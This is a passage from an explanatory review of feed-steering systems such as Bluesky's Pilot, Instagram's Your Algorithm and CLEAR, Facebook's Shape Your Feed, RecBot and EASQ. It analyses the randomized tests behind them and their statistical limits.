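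The other problem is that too few posts may meet all of a user's requirements. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 posts are about pets, and the user adds four requirements that each rule out half of what remains. Only about 12 posts meet them all, but the page has 20 places. The system has to fill the rest with posts that fail at least one requirement, and it may ignore one that matters more to the user. A Star Wars fan in the main study got posts that seemed unrelated to Star Wars, while the baseline feed had more Star Wars posts. A few people got empty feeds.

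The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for posts that didn't exist. Popowski and colleagues suggest searching a larger pool of posts or telling users when little fits their description. A platform with millions of new posts a day would more often have enough matches. It would still need a way to determine which requirements to relax first, and three levels of importance were not enough to express that. For example, a person might accept an older post if it is local, but not if it is about the weather.

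Like CTRL-Rec, this system scores posts one at a time, so it couldn't have produced a balanced feed whatever the interviewer asked. The researchers instructed the interviewer not to ask about the mix of posts. A single interview also can't account for wishes that people later change or forget. Compass, a tool for YouTube Shorts, addresses that problem.

### Correcting a feed while reading it

Another approach is to let people fix problems as they appear instead of trying to foresee them all. Several Bonsai users wanted this, because they had to leave the Bluesky app to change a rule, and by then the annoying post was gone. Pilot, the Bluesky tool for filtering posts and weighting authors and keywords, puts its controls inside the feed. When the control panel is open, Pilot highlights each post's author and some of its words. The user can click a highlighted author or word to remove similar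 posts or move them up or down.

Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, give the formula for its priority ranking:

priority = −log(2 + age in hours) + the weights the user has set

Without any weights, the feed is chronological. A weight keeps a post near the top for longer. If the logarithm is the natural one, a post with a weight of 1 stays ahead of a new post without a weight for about three and a half hours, and a post with a weight of 4 does so for about four and a half days. These durations are hard for users to guess from the weights. Two participants tried very high weights, including 10,000, to see what would happen, and two struggled to decide how much to change a weight. Pilot shows how it calculated each post's priority, which some participants found helpful.

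Seven people, six of whom worked or studied in science and technology, tried Pilot in sessions of about an hour. All seven said they felt more in control. They usually removed things as soon as they saw them, when it is easiest to say what is wrong. One valued being able to exclude an author without seeming rude by blocking them. Another liked being able to close the controls and just browse. The study did not compare Pilot with any other feed, and no participant used it in daily life.

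Pilot has no language model, so users have to find words that occur in the posts. One person looking for science fiction had to enter "sci-fi", "scifi" and "science fiction" separately. Another excluded the word "hard" to avoid discussions of a video game's difficulty, which would also remove any other post containing that word. A third couldn't find keywords that would reduce political posts and ranked their authors lower instead, a blunt solution that Bonsai's users were glad to escape.

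The two designs have complementary weaknesses, and El Malki and colleagues propose combining them. A user would point at a post, see which preference led the feed to include it, and change that preference in plain words. In the pet feed, someone who saw an adoption appeal could say that these are welcome as long as the dog looks happy. Users could then settle edge cases as they come up, without a long interview about cases they may never meet.

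However, it would only fix mistakes that users can see. If Bonsai wrongly treats every adoption appeal as an ad, the user never sees one and so can't point out the mistake. One Bonsai participant wanted to know how many posts the system had found and how many it had dropped, to learn what was missing. A newer Bluesky feed partly meets this need. Its settings panel shows the whole ranking process as it runs, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, published in September 2026. A list of recently rejected posts would be even more useful to someone wondering why they no longer see posts about old dogs.

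## Your Algorithm: editable interests on Instagram and Facebook

Your Algorithm shows Instagram and Facebook users a list of topics Meta's software infers they like, and lets them edit it. It has a far larger potential audience than any of the Bluesky systems. It also works inside an engagement-trained recommender, so people adjust the feed they already have instead of building a new one. Meta's engineers have published a detailed account of the system behind the list, including randomized tests of whether edits change what people see.

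### From Reels to a text box on Facebook

Instagram first tested the list in October 2025 on Reels, its short videos, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026). It launched the list in the United States on December 10, as Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reported, and later gave it to everyone using the app in English. Instagram extended the list to Explore, its page of suggested posts, in April 2026 and to the main feed on June 10. An edit in any of these places applies in all three, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

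Facebook went further on October 13 by adding a chatbot prompt where people can describe in their own words what they want more or less of (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). It already had an editable list of topics. The prompt covers the main feed and Reels, and according to Sunil, Meta told users that recommendations would adapt within the same session. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post. This is close to what the Bonsai paper proposed.

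Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the reasoning behind the feature in a post that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reprints. People used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, he wrote, but as recommendations took over, "that tool quietly stopped working". Instagram's ranking software had long grouped similar posts using embeddings, which people can't read. Language models can now name these groups, for example "men's fashion", which gives people something they can read and change.

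Few people may ever open the list, since users rarely touch ranking controls. Mosseri has shown prototypes that would make it more prominent. One opens the list when the user pulls down on the main feed, and another puts "more" and "less" buttons under each Reel. He warned that some of these might not work, according to The Next Web.

### What users can't ask for

When a reporter asked Instagram for "posts from people I follow", the app returned "no results found", according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. The feature accepts only topics, such as "rescue dogs" or "parenting humor". In an earlier test, described in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, asking to see fewer "ads" produced the same error. Instagram did accept requests to see less "sponsored content" and less "AI", but the reporter suspected that the "AI"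 request would reduce videos about AI and not those made with it.

Instagram also has a Following view, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, and a Favorites list, which gives the accounts a user adds to it priority in the main feed, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. But people have to open Following separately and add accounts to Favorites one at a time. Neither lets them ask for more posts from friends and fewer from strangers in the main feed.

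Many people seem to want posts from the people they follow. The Next Web reports that the most popular comments on Mosseri's post about the prototypes asked for this. Comments are a poor survey, since annoyed users are more likely to write them. Still, Instagram already records whom everyone follows, so this request should be easier to honor than one for parenting humor, and the lack of such an option looks like a product decision. In his post, Mosseri says recommendations keep people in feeds, and argues that friends now share personal moments in stories and private messages, leaving too few posts to fill a feed.

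Mosseri says Instagram is working on supporting requests about people, moods and types of content. For now, someone who wants calmer videos has to find a topic whose videos tend to be calm.

### How CLEAR builds the list

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the feature, which is also called CLEAR. Parts of the system have run for more than a year, and it now serves four places across Instagram and Facebook. Nearly all the results on how edits change a feed come from topics on Instagram, so they provide little evidence of how well Facebook handles a full written sentence.

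CLEAR starts with a language model that reads a condensed record of a person's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words. The record covers a range of topics as well as the latest ones, so that one long evening of cooking videos doesn't crowd out everything else. Some proposed interests are broad and others very specific.

A language model can easily propose an interest that sounds right for a person but has little basis in what they did. CLEAR therefore searches the person's history for events that support each proposed interest. It looks for posts whose content fits the interest and posts that tend to attract the same people as posts on that topic. An interest needs at least three supporting events to stay in the profile. If the same events support both "baking" and "sourdough", CLEAR can treat the two as duplicates for that person.

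The three-event rule makes the profile more accurate but less complete. Guo and colleagues compared the interests in each user's profile with a reference profile written by a language model. Without the rule, 69.9% of the interests matched the reference profile, and they covered 46.2% of it. With the rule, 77.4% matched, but coverage fell to 28.7%. Meta chose to show people fewer wrong guesses and accepted that many real interests would be missing.

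Cost also limits the list, because a platform has to pay to run the model for each user. Meta trained a small model for this task, and 81% of its first ten proposals matched interests that users had confirmed or supplied themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, did about as well on the first ten and better on the complete profile. But in an older cost comparison, it was about 216 times as expensive to run as Meta's model.

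The list also shows only part of what the recommender has learned. In a separate test, CLEAR could match just 54.4% of the events in people's histories to any interest it had kept. The ranking models can still learn from the other events, so deleting every topic on the list does not reset the feed.

Edits go into a separate record that overrides anything the language model infers later. An inferred interest can expire when its supporting events get old, but an edit stays until the user changes it. If someone removes "reality TV" and then watches ten reality clips the next week, the model may well infer the interest again, but it can't put reality TV back on the list. Requests on Threads expire within days.

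### Watched, but not wanted

Meta asked 393 users to review their lists, and they rated about 88.5% of the 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. Each user saw an average of 18 or 19 interests, about two of which were wrong.

People rejected only about one interest in nine. In 41% of rejections, they said they had viewed the content without having a personal interest in it, which amounts to a little under 5% of all listed interests. Another 29% of rejected interests were passing ones, 21% were of no personal interest at all, and about 9% were rejected for other reasons.

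In these cases, a person's behavior clearly misrepresents what they want. The history check can't catch this because it only confirms that the person watched the videos. Raising the threshold from three events to ten wouldn't help, since someone who can't stop watching videos of car crashes will have plenty of supporting events. The only way to find out what someone wants is to ask, and the list makes the question easy to answer because a person can recognize a wrong topic at a glance without having to think of it first.

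However, the 88.5% figure measures whether the list describes people correctly, and a correct description can still be unwelcome. A person might agree that they are interested in celebrity gossip but wish they weren't. In Khambatta and colleagues' terms, Meta's review was closer to asking about actual preferences than ideal ones. The share of listed topics that people would keep on reflection could be much lower.

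### What happens when someone adds "painting"

Suppose someone who has never watched a painting video adds "painting" to the list. CLEAR standardizes the text and runs the same policy checks it applies to inferred interests. The user gets an error message if the topic fails; otherwise, the interest takes effect at once. CLEAR doesn't require three supporting events here, because the user is saying what they want to see, not claiming a past interest in it.

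Next the system has to find some videos. It has four ways to do so:

- It searches for the words of the topic, along with rewritten versions that reflect the person's other interests.
- It looks for videos whose embeddings are close to the embedding of the topic.
- It starts from related videos in the person's history, if there are any, and finds others that appeal to the same people and are also about painting.
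- A generative model proposes candidates for that person and topic.

A separate model then scores how well each video fits the topic and removes those that don't fit. The remaining videos join the ordinary candidates before ranking. Alexandria, the browser extension for X, has no such step.

Painting videos would still tend to rank below the ordinary candidates, because the ranker has no evidence that this person engages with them. CLEAR therefore temporarily boosts their scores. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook also gives new interests extra weight for a limited period. CTRL-Rec's request weight instead lasts as long as the request. CLEAR can also reserve a few of the top positions for videos that match a recently added interest, so at least one is likely to appear even if the boost isn't enough.

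Together these steps could easily fill the feed with painting. To prevent that, CLEAR keeps a running count of the painting videos the person has recently seen, which shrinks with time. When the count is high, CLEAR promotes painting videos less, and when it is low, CLEAR can fetch new ones. Meta doesn't publish the rate, but suppose that each video adds 1 and the count halves every day. Eight videos on Monday would leave a count of 4 on Tuesday, 2 on Wednesday and 1 on Thursday. If the limit for fetching more were 2, CLEAR could start fetching again on Wednesday. The count also includes painting videos chosen by the ordinary recommender, so the two sources don't add up to too many.

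In a six-day randomized test, updating these counts in real time and adjusting the limit reduced Meta's measure of days with flooding by 15.4%, compared with counting once a day. A separate seven-day test changed how the system refreshes older interests. It no longer stopped fetching videos for an interest after a fixed time, and it gave most places to the interests that had gone longest without a video. This raised by 8.34% the share of active interests for which the user watched at least one matching video for three seconds or more.

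### Whether the videos arrive

Among people who added interests and then watched more than ten videos that day, the average user received at least one matching video the same day for 79.6% of their new interests. One video is a low bar, but it clearly tests whether the feed responds.

CLEAR's own scoring model determines which videos count as matches, so Guo and colleagues checked the matched videos themselves with a separate language model. They found that 87.2% were on topic, so about one in eight were mistakes. The Engadget reporter who added "snowboarding" last winter saw one when Instagram showed a skiing clip labeled "snowboarding". If each new interest had received only one video, this error rate would lower the 79.6% to about 69%. Many interests probably received several, so the true figure should be between the two.

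Some of those videos would have appeared in users' feeds anyway. To find out how many, Meta randomly assigned users to five versions of the system, each with one more part switched off than the one before.

| What Meta had switched off | Same-day delivery, compared with the full system |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 points lower |
| Ranking boosts and reserved top positions | 19.8 points lower |
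| Those two and the filters for unwanted topics | No further measurable change |
| All of those and the search for matching videos | 33.5 points lower |

The full system therefore added 33.5 percentage points. Guo and colleagues defined delivery slightly more narrowly in this test, so the figure isn't exactly comparable with the 79.6%, but subtracting it gives a rough estimate. Out of ten newly added interests, about eight got a video the same day, and between four and five would have got one from the ordinary recommender. People often add topics they already watch, and popular topics eventually appear in most feeds. A list like this is presumably most useful for the three or four interests that needed the system.

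How much credit each part gets depends on the order in which Meta removed them. Meta switched off the boosts first, so their 8.7 points are what they add to a system that already has everything else. It switched off the search for matching videos last, so the search's 13.7 points are what it adds by itself. That result is still good evidence that retrieval matters, because getting painting videos into the pool made a substantial difference even without any help in the ranking.

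Over a longer period, 82.6% of eligible users with at least one declared interest had matching videos in at least 5% of their recommendations. Guo and colleagues don't report what share of Instagram's users have ever declared an interest.

### What happens when someone removes "reality TV"

Removing a topic takes it off the list and turns on a filter. The existing filter works on clusters, which are groups of similar videos the recommender has formed. If a user removes reality TV, for example, the filter removes the corresponding clusters after retrieval. But a clip of two contestants arguing might be in a celebrity news cluster and get through.

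Meta tested an addition to the filter that compares ordinary recommendations with the unwanted topic and ranks similar ones lower, whatever cluster they are in. Guo and colleagues found that the share of removed topics still appearing in people's recommended videos was 11.8% lower on the same day with the addition than with the filter alone. It was 21.8% lower at seven days, 15.3% at 14 days and 24.0% at 28 days.

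These are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't give the original rate, so readers can't tell whether the control often fails or nearly always works. If 40% of removed topics had reappeared on the first day with the old filter, about 35% would have done so with the new one. If the old rate had been 5%, the new one would be 4.4%. The test also didn't include a feed without any filter, so it can't show how much effect the whole removal system has.

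Meta has published an absolute success rate for additions, but only the improvement for removals, where a failure can hurt someone. This is a serious gap, because seeing less of something may matter more to people than seeing more of something else. The Facebook user with health anxiety, for example, needed to know how often distressing posts would come back.

### More likes and less time per video

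Guo and colleagues also report how people responded to videos that matched their declared interests. The table compares these videos with the other recommendations the same people saw on Reels, and with videos that people watched through Instagram's search.

| Response to videos matching a declared interest | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times as many |
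| Positive taps for each negative tap on "more" or "less" style controls | 6.44 against 2.95 | Not reported |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points more often | 8.4 points less often |
| Average dwell time | 10% shorter | 26% longer |

People liked about 116 of every 1,000 videos that matched a declared interest and 99 of every 1,000 others. When they used the controls to rate videos, 13% of their taps on matching videos were negative, compared with 25% on the rest. Yet they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent less time on them.

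A hopeful interpretation is that people got what they had asked for and were less tempted to linger. Higher approval with shorter viewing is roughly what a better feed might produce in the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and it resembles what Khambatta and colleagues found with ideal-preference articles. A platform that ranked only by dwell time would demote these videos, even though people rated them more favorably.

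But the same numbers could come from a system that is worse at choosing videos for a new topic. The ranker can't predict well which painting videos a newcomer will enjoy, and CLEAR pushes some of them to the top regardless. About one in eight of the videos it promotes is off-topic. If people skipped those 12.5 percentage points more often than ordinary recommendations, that alone would explain the entire difference in skips. Under this explanation, people like the well-chosen videos and skip a larger number of poorly chosen ones.

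Differences between topics could explain it too. People may add hobbies and animals, which attract quick likes, and leave out drama and arguments, which hold attention without earning approval. Matching videos might also be shorter. A viewer who finishes a 20-second painting clip spends less time on it than one who quits halfway through a minute-long story.

A like doesn't always mean that someone wants more posts of the same kind. Meta (2022) noted that people using Show More/Show Less, an earlier Facebook control, sometimes liked a post and then asked to see less of that kind, perhaps because they had seen enough. Someone who has just added "painting" to their interests might also press "like" to train the feed, knowing that Instagram takes likes into account.

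Even the comparison within one group of people can mislead, because Guo and colleagues pooled everyone's videos. Suppose two people each watch 200 videos, and one likes 20% of them while the other likes 5%, whether or not the videos match a declared interest. Half of the first person's videos match, but only 10% of the second person's do. Together they like 21 of 120 matching videos (17.5%) and 29 of 280 others (10.4%). The pooled figures show a large gap even though neither person prefers matching videos.

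Declared interests look much better in the comparison with search results, but people search differently from how they scroll. Someone looking for one particular video will skip many results and like few.

Finally, CLEAR labels any video that fits a declared topic as a match, including ordinary recommendations that the person's request didn't bring into the feed. The table therefore compares two kinds of content within a single feed, and Guo and colleagues rightly call it descriptive. It can't show how people would have responded if Instagram had ignored their edits.

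### What the randomized tests left out

Meta's randomized tests measured whether matching videos arrived, whether unwanted topics reappeared and whether one topic flooded the feed. Guo and colleagues report no randomized result on satisfaction, retention or wellbeing. The closest result is the 8.34% rise in interests with a video that someone watched for three seconds, which would probably rise whenever the system supplied more matching videos.

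In the five-version experiment, everyone whose results counted had added an interest, and whether the system acted on it was random. Comparing the full system with the version that had everything switched off would therefore show how following the request affected people, separately from any pleasure they took in being asked. Instagram could have compared likes, total time and return visits in the two groups, and surveyed both about whether their time was well spent. Meta may have done so internally, but the paper reports only delivery. Meta has published randomized results on user responses for another system, Shape Your Feed, which works by conversation on Facebook.

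CLEAR provides strong evidence for one of the five meanings of "better". When people add a topic, the feed does more of what they ask, and the effect is large enough for them to notice.

### How a request turns into behavior

Declared interests soon affect engagement-based ranking too. CLEAR never changes the ranking models directly, but people's responses to the videos it imports become part of the models' usual training data. Guo and colleagues describe a cycle of "import, teach, harvest, and re-teach". For a declared interest in painting, CLEAR first imports painting videos because the ranker wouldn't yet choose any. The ranker learns what the person likes about painting from which videos they watch and skip. It then begins to choose painting videos by itself, and CLEAR imports fewer. If painting later fades from the feed, CLEAR can import more.

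This makes up for how little explicit feedback people give. Meta reported in 2022 that such feedback was a few orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary interactions, so there might be one "show less" for every thousand likes and clicks. Someone who adds "painting" to their interests may go on to respond to dozens of painting videos, and these responses reveal preferences they might struggle to put into words, such as liking watercolors and being bored by oils. Bonsai ignores engagement, so it would need another written rule for each of these preferences.

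The drawback is that a person's behavior can undermine a request they may have made to correct that behavior. Suppose someone adds "Spanish lessons" because they want to learn the language, then skips most of the lessons when they are tired at night. The ranker learns to predict that they will skip Spanish lessons. By then the boost has expired, so the lessons are ranked on predicted engagement and fall below other posts. If the person does watch a few, they are likely to pick the funniest ones, and the feed may drift toward comedy about learning Spanish, which still counts as on topic.

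CLEAR's system for resupplying old interests may not protect the lessons, because after an initial period it fetches more videos for an interest only if the person's recent views of that topic are above a certain threshold. An interest that someone keeps ignoring can apparently stop getting new videos even though it remains on their list. This is sensible if they have changed their mind, but unhelpful if they added the topic because they tend to ignore it.

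The cycle can also create the evidence used to infer new interests. After CLEAR shows someone painting videos and they watch three, those views can support a new inferred interest, such as "art restoration". The person might welcome the discovery, but the history check is then partly confirming what the system chose to show them. Some of the interests that people later reject as "viewed without personal interest" could begin this way.

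A person's viewing habits are less likely to undermine a request to see less of a topic than a request to see more. If a reality TV clip slips through and the person watches it to the end, the ranker may learn to favor similar clips, but the removal stays in force and CLEAR goes on filtering them. A request for more of a topic gradually comes to depend on what the person watches.

Meta has not published a test of the full cycle, so nobody outside the company can tell how often a declared interest lasts and how often it fades. As a simple safeguard, Instagram could ask a follow-up question like Facebook's when someone keeps skipping a topic they added. The answer could show whether they have lost interest in Spanish or would just rather have the lessons in the morning.

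## Randomized tests on live platforms: Facebook, a shopping app and a short-video app

Meta's randomized tests of Your Algorithm show that people get the videos they ask for, but Guo and colleagues report no result from those tests on whether people were happier with the feed. Three other A/B tests on live platforms measured how people responded. Meta tested Shape Your Feed on Facebook. Researchers mostly from Alibaba tested RecBot on the homepage of a large Asian shopping app. Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested EASQ, which trains a ranker on viewers' answers to a one-question survey.

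All three teams reported improvements, mostly of between 0.1% and 3%. Only the RecBot test let people type what they wanted.

### From a tap on Facebook to a written profile

Facebook users who reject a post have usually had to choose from stock reasons such as "spam". *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the post and writes more specific options, shown as buttons called pills. Under a clip of two celebrities arguing, the pills might include celebrity breakups as a topic or shouting as a style. Users can also type preferences on a settings page, or tell Meta's AI assistant by text or voice.

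A language model adds each preference, however it comes in, to a written profile of the person's likes and dislikes. It merges duplicates, strengthens preferences that recur, removes contradictions and adds related interests. A new like also starts a search for matching posts. A small ranking model keeps the matches with the highest predicted engagement, so someone who asks for home-repair posts gets the ones they are most likely to click or watch, which may not be the most useful.

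When the person opens Facebook, the system adds some of these posts to the ordinary candidates. A language model then scores how well each candidate fits the profile, with negative scores for posts that match a dislike. The system removes posts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest by

final score = α · fit with profile + (1 − α) · predicted engagement

where α is the weight on the profile. Meta doesn't publish α or the threshold, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the threshold is −0.5 and the user has asked for home repair and rejected celebrity breakups.

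| Post | Fit with profile | Predicted engagement | Final score, α = 0.4 | Final score, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity breakup | −0.8 | 0.9 | Removed | Removed |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Fixing a leaking tap | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

At the lower weight, the holiday photo ranks above the repair video. The threshold excludes the breakup post at either weight. Without it, the post would have scored 0.73 at α = 0.1 and ranked first. A platform that gave requests very little weight could therefore ignore what people asked to see more of while still removing what they rejected.

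Facebook's older ranking signals were poor at identifying posts that clashed with a user's profile. Xu and colleagues compared the predicted probability that a user would tap "Show less" on posts that fitted the profile and on posts that didn't. The 90th percentile was 0.208 for posts that fitted and 0.199 for posts that didn't, when it should have been lower for posts that fitted. Predictions of "Show more" were higher for posts that fitted, as expected, at 0.289 against 0.212.

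The language model that replaced them is better but still makes many mistakes. It found 75% of the real matches, and 76% of the posts it called matches were real ones. It agreed with human labels in 95.8% of 1,029 test cases, but always answering "no match" would have been right about 92% of the time, because only about 8% of the cases were matches.

### Fewer dislikes, but only when Facebook acted on the taps

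Meta ran the test for several months on randomly chosen adults in the United States and Canada. It gave one group the full system and another group the new pills without the re-ranking, and compared both with ordinary Facebook. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Change from ordinary Facebook | New pills only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Interface clicks | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
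| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

The pills-only group makes this test much more informative than most. People in both groups could tell Facebook exactly what was wrong with a post, and they used the controls about equally often. Dismissals and dislikes fell only in the group where Facebook changed the feed in response, so better buttons or the pleasure of being asked can't explain the difference.

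People also preferred the specific pills to stock reasons. When both appeared together with the same styling and equal exposure, the pills received 76% of selections.

Users in the test could only tap pills, not type requests, because Meta didn't want differences between interfaces to affect the result. Tapping a pill is about the easiest form of steering, because the user has just seen the offending post and a language model has already put the complaint into words. The people who struggled to describe their sense of humor to Bonsai, the Bluesky feed builder, had no such help. But users can't tap a pill to request something the feed has never shown them. The results therefore can't predict the effects of the written prompts that Facebook introduced in October 2026.

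The gain in new interests is tiny, but companies act on gains of this size. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test in which a video service showed short explanations for its recommendations to tens of millions of members. Viewing of unfamiliar titles rose by 0.2% and sessions in which people found something to play rose by 0.3%, which the company considered meaningful for a single feature.

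### Typed commands on a shopping app

*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a randomized test of a language-steerable feed. Its system, RecBot, lets shoppers type a command while they browse a shopping app's homepage, and changes the next set of products in response.

One shopper saw short skirts and asked for long ones for autumn. They then asked for light blue, set a budget of around 200, and ruled out floral dresses. In the fourth round they found a dress they loved. RecBot had to keep applying the earlier commands, since a light blue dress over budget would not have met the shopper's request.

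A language model sorts each command into things the shopper wants and things they don't, and into strict conditions and looser tastes. "Under $50" is a strict condition, so a filter removes everything that fails it. The remaining products get a score:

score = fit with what the shopper wants − β · similarity to what they don't want

The first term combines the product's description with the shopper's history, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping dislikes in a separate term avoids the error that Zhou and colleagues found in ordinary embeddings, where asking for less of something could bring up more of it. This matters because about 57% of the commands on the live app were negative.

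The A/B test ran for three months. The table gives the average change from the existing recommender.

| Measure | Change with RecBot |
|---|---|
| Negative feedback | −0.71% |
| Variety of product categories shown | +0.88% |
| Variety of product categories clicked | +1.44% |
| Page views | +0.56% |
| Items added to cart | +1.28% |
| Total sales value | +1.40% |

Tang and colleagues also checked whether the products shown after a command met all its requirements. The analysis covered about 180,000 interactions. The products did meet them in 88.9% of cases as rated by human judges, and in 87.5% as rated by a language model. That is a good success rate for a live system, though about one command in nine failed. Shopping is also a fairly easy setting, because software can check a product's price and color. Checking whether a video is calm is harder, because no data field records that.

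The increase in variety is some evidence that steering a feed doesn't narrow what people see. But the increase was in kinds of products, and people who browse a wider range of products may still avoid posts from the other political party.

Sales are harder to interpret, because shoppers may have found what they were looking for or bought things they would otherwise have done without. People deliberate more over a purchase than over watching another clip, so purchases are a better sign of what they want than dwell time. But the paper has no figures for returned goods or later regret, which would help to separate the two explanations.

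Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for these changes, so readers can't tell how much of a 0.71% fall might be due to chance. The omission is common in this field. *Statistical Inference* (2021) examined 111 papers that proposed recommender algorithms at RecSys, a major recommender-systems conference, and found that over half appeared to use no significance test.

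### The shoppers who complained more

Tang and colleagues found that the results also differed by how often shoppers had given negative feedback in the past. The control group could choose complaints from a list, while the RecBot group could type instead. Negative feedback fell by 2.4% to 3.3% among people with low to moderately high rates of past complaints but rose by 1.6% among the most dissatisfied, who had complained 100 to 200 times.

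These figures seem inconsistent with the overall fall of just 0.71%, but both could be right if the most dissatisfied shoppers produced nearly half of all negative feedback. That is possible, since someone who complains a hundred times adds a hundred complaints to the total. Tang and colleagues don't report each group's share, and the group analysis may also have covered different people or dates from the overall result.

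They attribute the rise to such users rarely seeing anything they like and needing more than better recommendations. Another possibility is that typing made complaining easier. If the app counted a typed "no more floral dresses" as negative feedback, people who used the new tool well would have looked less satisfied. The paper defines the measure only as the frequency of signals of dissatisfaction, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Either way, the test found no improvement for these users, who had the most reason to instruct the feed.

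### A ranker trained on satisfaction answers

EASQ also uses stated preferences, but viewers don't write anything. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small survey that appears at the bottom of a playing video and asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" without stopping the video. The survey appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

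The survey appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a response, so the company receives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. If it mixed the answers into the training data, they would have little effect because there is so much more data on clicks and watch time.

EASQ therefore gives the answers their own small part of the model. Training a model means reducing its loss, a number that measures its mistakes, and here the loss has three parts:

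total loss = behavior loss + λ₁ · satisfaction loss + λ₂ · alignment loss

Suppose a viewer watches a prank clip to the end but taps "Dissatisfied", then watches only half of a guitar lesson but taps "Satisfied". The behavior loss may favor the prank. The satisfaction loss trains the separate part of the model to rank the lesson first, so that these few answers don't disturb what the main ranker has learned from behavior. The alignment loss then uses the separate part's scores as a reference to push the main ranker, which alone orders the live feed, toward the lesson. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the answers count.

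Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two settings that the paper doesn't name.

| Change from the existing ranker | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

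Satisfaction and watch time rose together, as they had in Meta's test on Facebook Reels but not in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues. The timing of the question probably matters, because Kuaishou asks about a video while it is still playing and has already held the viewer's attention. A viewer can be satisfied with each of 60 clips in a row and still regret the hour spent watching them.

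Li and colleagues compared the survey answers with behavior and found that videos rated "Satisfied" also had more positive behavior than usual, which suggests people weren't tapping at random. But the survey is useful only where it disagrees with behavior, as with the prank clip, and the comparison doesn't show how accurate the answers are in those cases.

Seven days is too short to support Li and colleagues' interpretation of the extra time in the app as a sign of sustained value. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, for example, the effect on watch time reversed between the third week and the third month.

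### Judging a video and instructing a feed

Viewers who rate a video, like the people who rated tweets in the Twitter audit, don't have to put their preferences into words. Their ratings can also improve the feed for the great majority of users, who never answer a survey, whereas a typed command mostly benefits the person who typed it.

But ratings cover only what the feed has already shown, and they record how someone feels while watching. A written request can express a plan that those feelings don't support.

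A person's rating and request can therefore conflict without the person being confused. A viewer who has asked for no cooking videos might still tap "Satisfied" on one that slips through. If they made the request because cooking videos used to bore them, the feed could try another. If they made it because they are trying to stop snacking at midnight, the feed should follow the request. The platform can't determine which reason applies from the rating or the request, so it would have to ask.

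Facebook's pills combine the two approaches. A person reacts to a post they have just seen, and the reaction becomes a written preference for later posts. This works best for removing content, where Shape Your Feed also had its largest effects.

### How averages hide the people who steer

Xu and colleagues concede that few users give the system any input, and that people who rarely touch the controls will mostly get the ordinary ranking. Their results nevertheless average over everyone. A feature that does a lot for a few people can then look almost worthless, a problem known as dilution. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, a paper from Airbnb, give the basic relationship:

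average effect on everyone = share who use the feature × average effect on those who use it

Percentage changes need more care, because people who steer may account for a larger or smaller share of the total than their share of users. Suppose 1,000 people dislike 1,000 posts a month between them, and the 50 who steer account for 200 of those dislikes. If steering cuts their dislikes by 10%, the total falls by 20, or 2%. Dividing that 2% by their 20% share of the dislikes gives the correct 10%. Dividing it by their 5% share of users would give 40%, which is four times too large.

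Applied to Facebook's results, this gives very different answers for different measures.

| Share of the total that comes from people who steer | Change among them behind −2.74% in dislikes | Change among them behind +0.16% in new interests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2.74% | +0.16% |
| 50% | −5.5% | +0.32% |
| 10% | −27% | +1.6% |
| 5% | −55% | +3.2% |

In this test, people steered by telling Facebook what was wrong with a post. Those who steer are therefore largely people who already dislike posts, and they probably account for a large share of all dislikes. The figure for dislikes likely belongs near the top of the table, so the true effect on these users may be only a few percent. They account for a much smaller share of everything that Facebook users read and watch, so their gain in new interests could be ten or twenty times the average.

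Data from another recommender show how unevenly people complain. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 60% of users reported fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw, while 3.9% reported at least one in 100. If everyone saw the same number of videos and the 3.9% reported two in 100 on average, this group would have made about a third of all reports.

To measure the effect on people who steer, a fair test would compare them with people in the control group who would have used the text box. Nobody can identify those people, because they never saw the box. Deng and colleagues partly solve this problem by looking at people who had the feature and ignored it. The feature can't have affected them, so any difference between them and similar people in the control group is noise, which the analysis can subtract.

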